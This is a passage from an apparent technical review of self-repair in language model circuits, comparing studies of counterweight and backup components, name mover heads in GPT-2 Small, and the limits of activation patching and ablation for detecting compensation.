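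They found that, for doses between −1 and +1, E roughly follows a straight line:

E = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution at dose 0, when the core no longer distinguishes the statements, and γ is the slope. Ahmad and colleagues call a component a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning it contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and a relay if γ is positive, because it then passes the core's signal on and contributes less as that signal weakens.

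The experimenters studied 81 later components, most of them single neurons, and fitted a line for each at doses of +1, 0 and −1. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 components, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. In further runs at +½ and −½, the lines explained 65 to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Beyond −1 the response levelled off.

The weights partly predict the strength of the coupling. In each model, the slope tended to be steeper when what a later component reads from the residual stream more closely matched what the core writes to it, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. The match doesn't predict the slope's sign, and it correlates with a component's contribution in the intact model about as well as with the slope's steepness.

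The GPT-2 Small test used a circuit that other researchers had already mapped. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured the circuit's ten heads in later layers. Seven responded linearly to the dose, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13.

Two of the other three heads hardly responded. The third, the negative name mover 11.10, responded nonlinearly. It seems to receive the name movers' signal largely through head 10.7, which was free to change. When the experimenters clamped head 10.7 together with the two name movers, head 11.10's response became nearly linear and its slope almost quadrupled, so changes in head 10.7 had been masking most of that response.

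### What a negative slope leaves open

A negative slope doesn't make a component an opponent, since the graded backup in the a + b example has one too. One also has to know what the component contributes before the intervention. The fitted lines give quite different answers for different counterweights:

| Counterweight | Dose +1 (intact) | Dose 0 | Dose −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neuron 13033 in layer 27 of Qwen | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
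| neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| a direction in head 20, layer 22 of Mistral | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

The Qwen neuron fits the claim well. It opposes the right answer in the intact model and still opposes it, less strongly, when the core's signal is gone. At dose 0, about two thirds of the 52 counterweights, including the strongest, still push towards the wrong answer, so they can't be replacing the core's contribution.

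Neuron 4907 contributes almost nothing in the intact model and begins to help as the signal fades, as a graded backup would. The direction in head 20 already helps in the intact model and helps more as the signal fades. Judging by their fitted lines, about nine of the 52 counterweights support the right answer in the intact model, though most only slightly. Head 10.0 in GPT-2 Small also counts as a counterweight, although it is one of the three name movers.

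When the dose is below zero, a neuron in Gemma goes from opposing the right answer by 2.1 logits, summed over both statements, to supporting it by 3.9. At that dose the core pushes strongly towards the wrong answer, so a component that always opposes the core will support the right one. The change of sign is therefore not evidence of a backup.

The straight line is also weaker evidence against a switch than it looks. A smooth curve through the same three doses predicted the half doses with about a sixth of the line's squared error, so the response bends a little. More importantly, each point is an average over roughly 500 statement pairs, and that average could rise smoothly even if a component switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair.

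The choice of components limits the claim further. Ahmad and colleagues selected those that strongly raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "false" or "fake". This sample would have missed a backup that works through less recognizable directions, so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about the rest of the model. The four large models were also tested on only one task, with measurements at a single token. The pretrained versions of these models responded similarly, which suggests that instruction tuning didn't create the effect.

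Their estimate for normalization also needs careful interpretation. In three example neurons, changes in the final divisor could explain at most 4.5% of the change in contribution, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate of roughly 30%, but the two figures are shares of different quantities. The interventions also differ. Deleting a head usually shortens the residual stream, whereas reversing a neuron's signal replaces it with one of similar size and need not shorten the stream. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalization matters for deletions and still recommend freezing the divisor in those cases.

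### Effects that depend on other components

Another way to study compensation is to ask how one component's effect changes with the state of the others. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call this dependence an interaction. They measure it by comparing two kinds of patching:

interaction = effect of removing the head from the clean run − effect of restoring it in the corrupted run

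Restoring the clean output of name mover 9.9 in a corrupted run raised the score by 2.58, but removing that output from the clean run lowered the score by only 0.29. The interaction is the removal effect minus the restoration effect, or about −2.28 when calculated before rounding. Head 9.9 ranks first in the model by restoration but twelfth by removal.

If everything downstream responded linearly, the two effects would be equal. The large gap therefore seems to conflict with the linear responses that Ahmad and colleagues found, but the two studies used different prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues took the corrupted activations from sentences with three unrelated names. When they only swapped the two names, as the dose experiment did, the interactions nearly disappeared. They also prove that an interaction can't be large if the two prompts produce similar activations, unless the network's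 response between them is strongly curved. Closely matched prompts may therefore have made the responses look more linear than they would with more varied substitutes.

A negative interaction could come from either a backup or an opponent. Removing the name movers and then measuring each later head again is more informative. Each effect below is how much the score falls when the experimenter removes that head, so a negative number means the head was lowering the score.

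| Head | Wang's label | Slope, Ahmad and colleagues | Effect, name movers present | Effect, name movers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −0.89 | −1.25 | +0.27 |
| 11.2 | backup | −0.13 | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| 10.2 | backup | −0.08 | +0.05 | +0.31 |

Heads 11.2 and 10.2 have similar slopes and the same label in Wang's circuit. In the intact model, however, head 11.2 is an opponent that ends up helping, while head 10.2 does very little until the name movers are removed. Both forms of self-repair therefore occur among the backup heads, and the slope alone doesn't distinguish them.

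Removing the name movers changed the effects of three other heads on Wang's list, 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, by at most 0.02. These heads copy names much as the name movers do, but in this test they neither compensated for the missing name movers nor reduced any opposition to the correct answer.

Removing components can also make others harmful. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the score by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raised the score by 1.44 while the circuit was intact, but lowered it by 1.08 once the circuit was ablated. This is the reverse of self-repair, and an experimenter who ablated only the circuit would overestimate its heads' combined contribution.

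Patching one component at a time can miss interactions altogether. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider a component A that feeds a component B, so that B's value follows b = ma + c. If the experimenter patches only A, then b moves along that line. If the experimenter patches only B, then a stays at its original value a₀. Now suppose that the output also contains a term proportional to

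(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

Single patching cannot reveal the term, because one of the brackets is zero in every such experiment. The experimenter has to set both values at once, as the nested intervention does.

Kadu and colleagues did this in GPT-2 Small for one connection, between a name mover and an earlier head that steers the name movers away from the repeated name. When they held the name mover's output at fixed values, changing the earlier head altered the name mover's effect by a median of only 2.6% of its usual size. They regard the result as exploratory, but it suggests that some effects stay about the same when another part of the circuit changes.

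### Looking for a real backup

Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model, with the same activation, the same slope and no effect when ablated. Any method that scores components one by one in the intact model must then rank the two equally. Gong and colleagues therefore rank components by how much their effects grow once the main ones are ablated. The size of an effect is roughly the square of the change in the model's output. Because squaring discards the sign, an opponent whose effect merely shrinks would rank low, while a backup that gains influence would rank high. Applied to the effects in the table above, a simplified version gives head 10.2 a score of 0.31² − 0.05² = 0.09. Head 10.7 gets 0.27² − 1.25² = −1.49, because its effect shrinks.

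The high ranking of Wang's backup heads is therefore some of the best evidence that self-repair in GPT-2 Small isn't only opposition. But the score covers changes in the probabilities of all tokens, not only the two names, and a head can outrank most of the others with only modest growth. This may explain why the backup heads rank high even though the effect of three of them on the names hardly changed.

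Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while freezing the heads selected by their method, which kept those heads' outputs at their original values. The score fell sharply, so these heads account for much of the repair. But freezing would also stop a head that already opposed the name movers from reducing its opposition, so this second test can't show whether the repair was a new response or a weakening of existing opposition.

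The evidence for a true backup would be stronger if removing it from the intact model had no effect, and if slightly weakening the main component's signal left the backup's contribution unchanged. Ahmad and colleagues say that their experiments don't rule out such a component. An experimenter could look for one by lowering the dose in small steps and checking each prompt separately for a sudden rise in the component's contribution.

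At dose 0, the component should also push towards the right answer, not merely stop pushing against it. Head 10.2 comes close to meeting this condition, since its effect grows from almost nothing to 0.31. But on average it responds gradually to the dose, so it looks more like the graded backup than the switch.

The component should also perform the same function on natural text when the main component is weak. Otherwise the response could be an artifact of the intervention. Liu and Chen showed with their planted units that a patch can activate pathways that natural inputs never use. Some of the backup name movers have passed a version of this test, since Rushing and Nanda saw them copying names on ordinary text with nothing ablated. Repeating that observation on other heads requires no ablation, but it does require finding texts on which the name movers fail by themselves.
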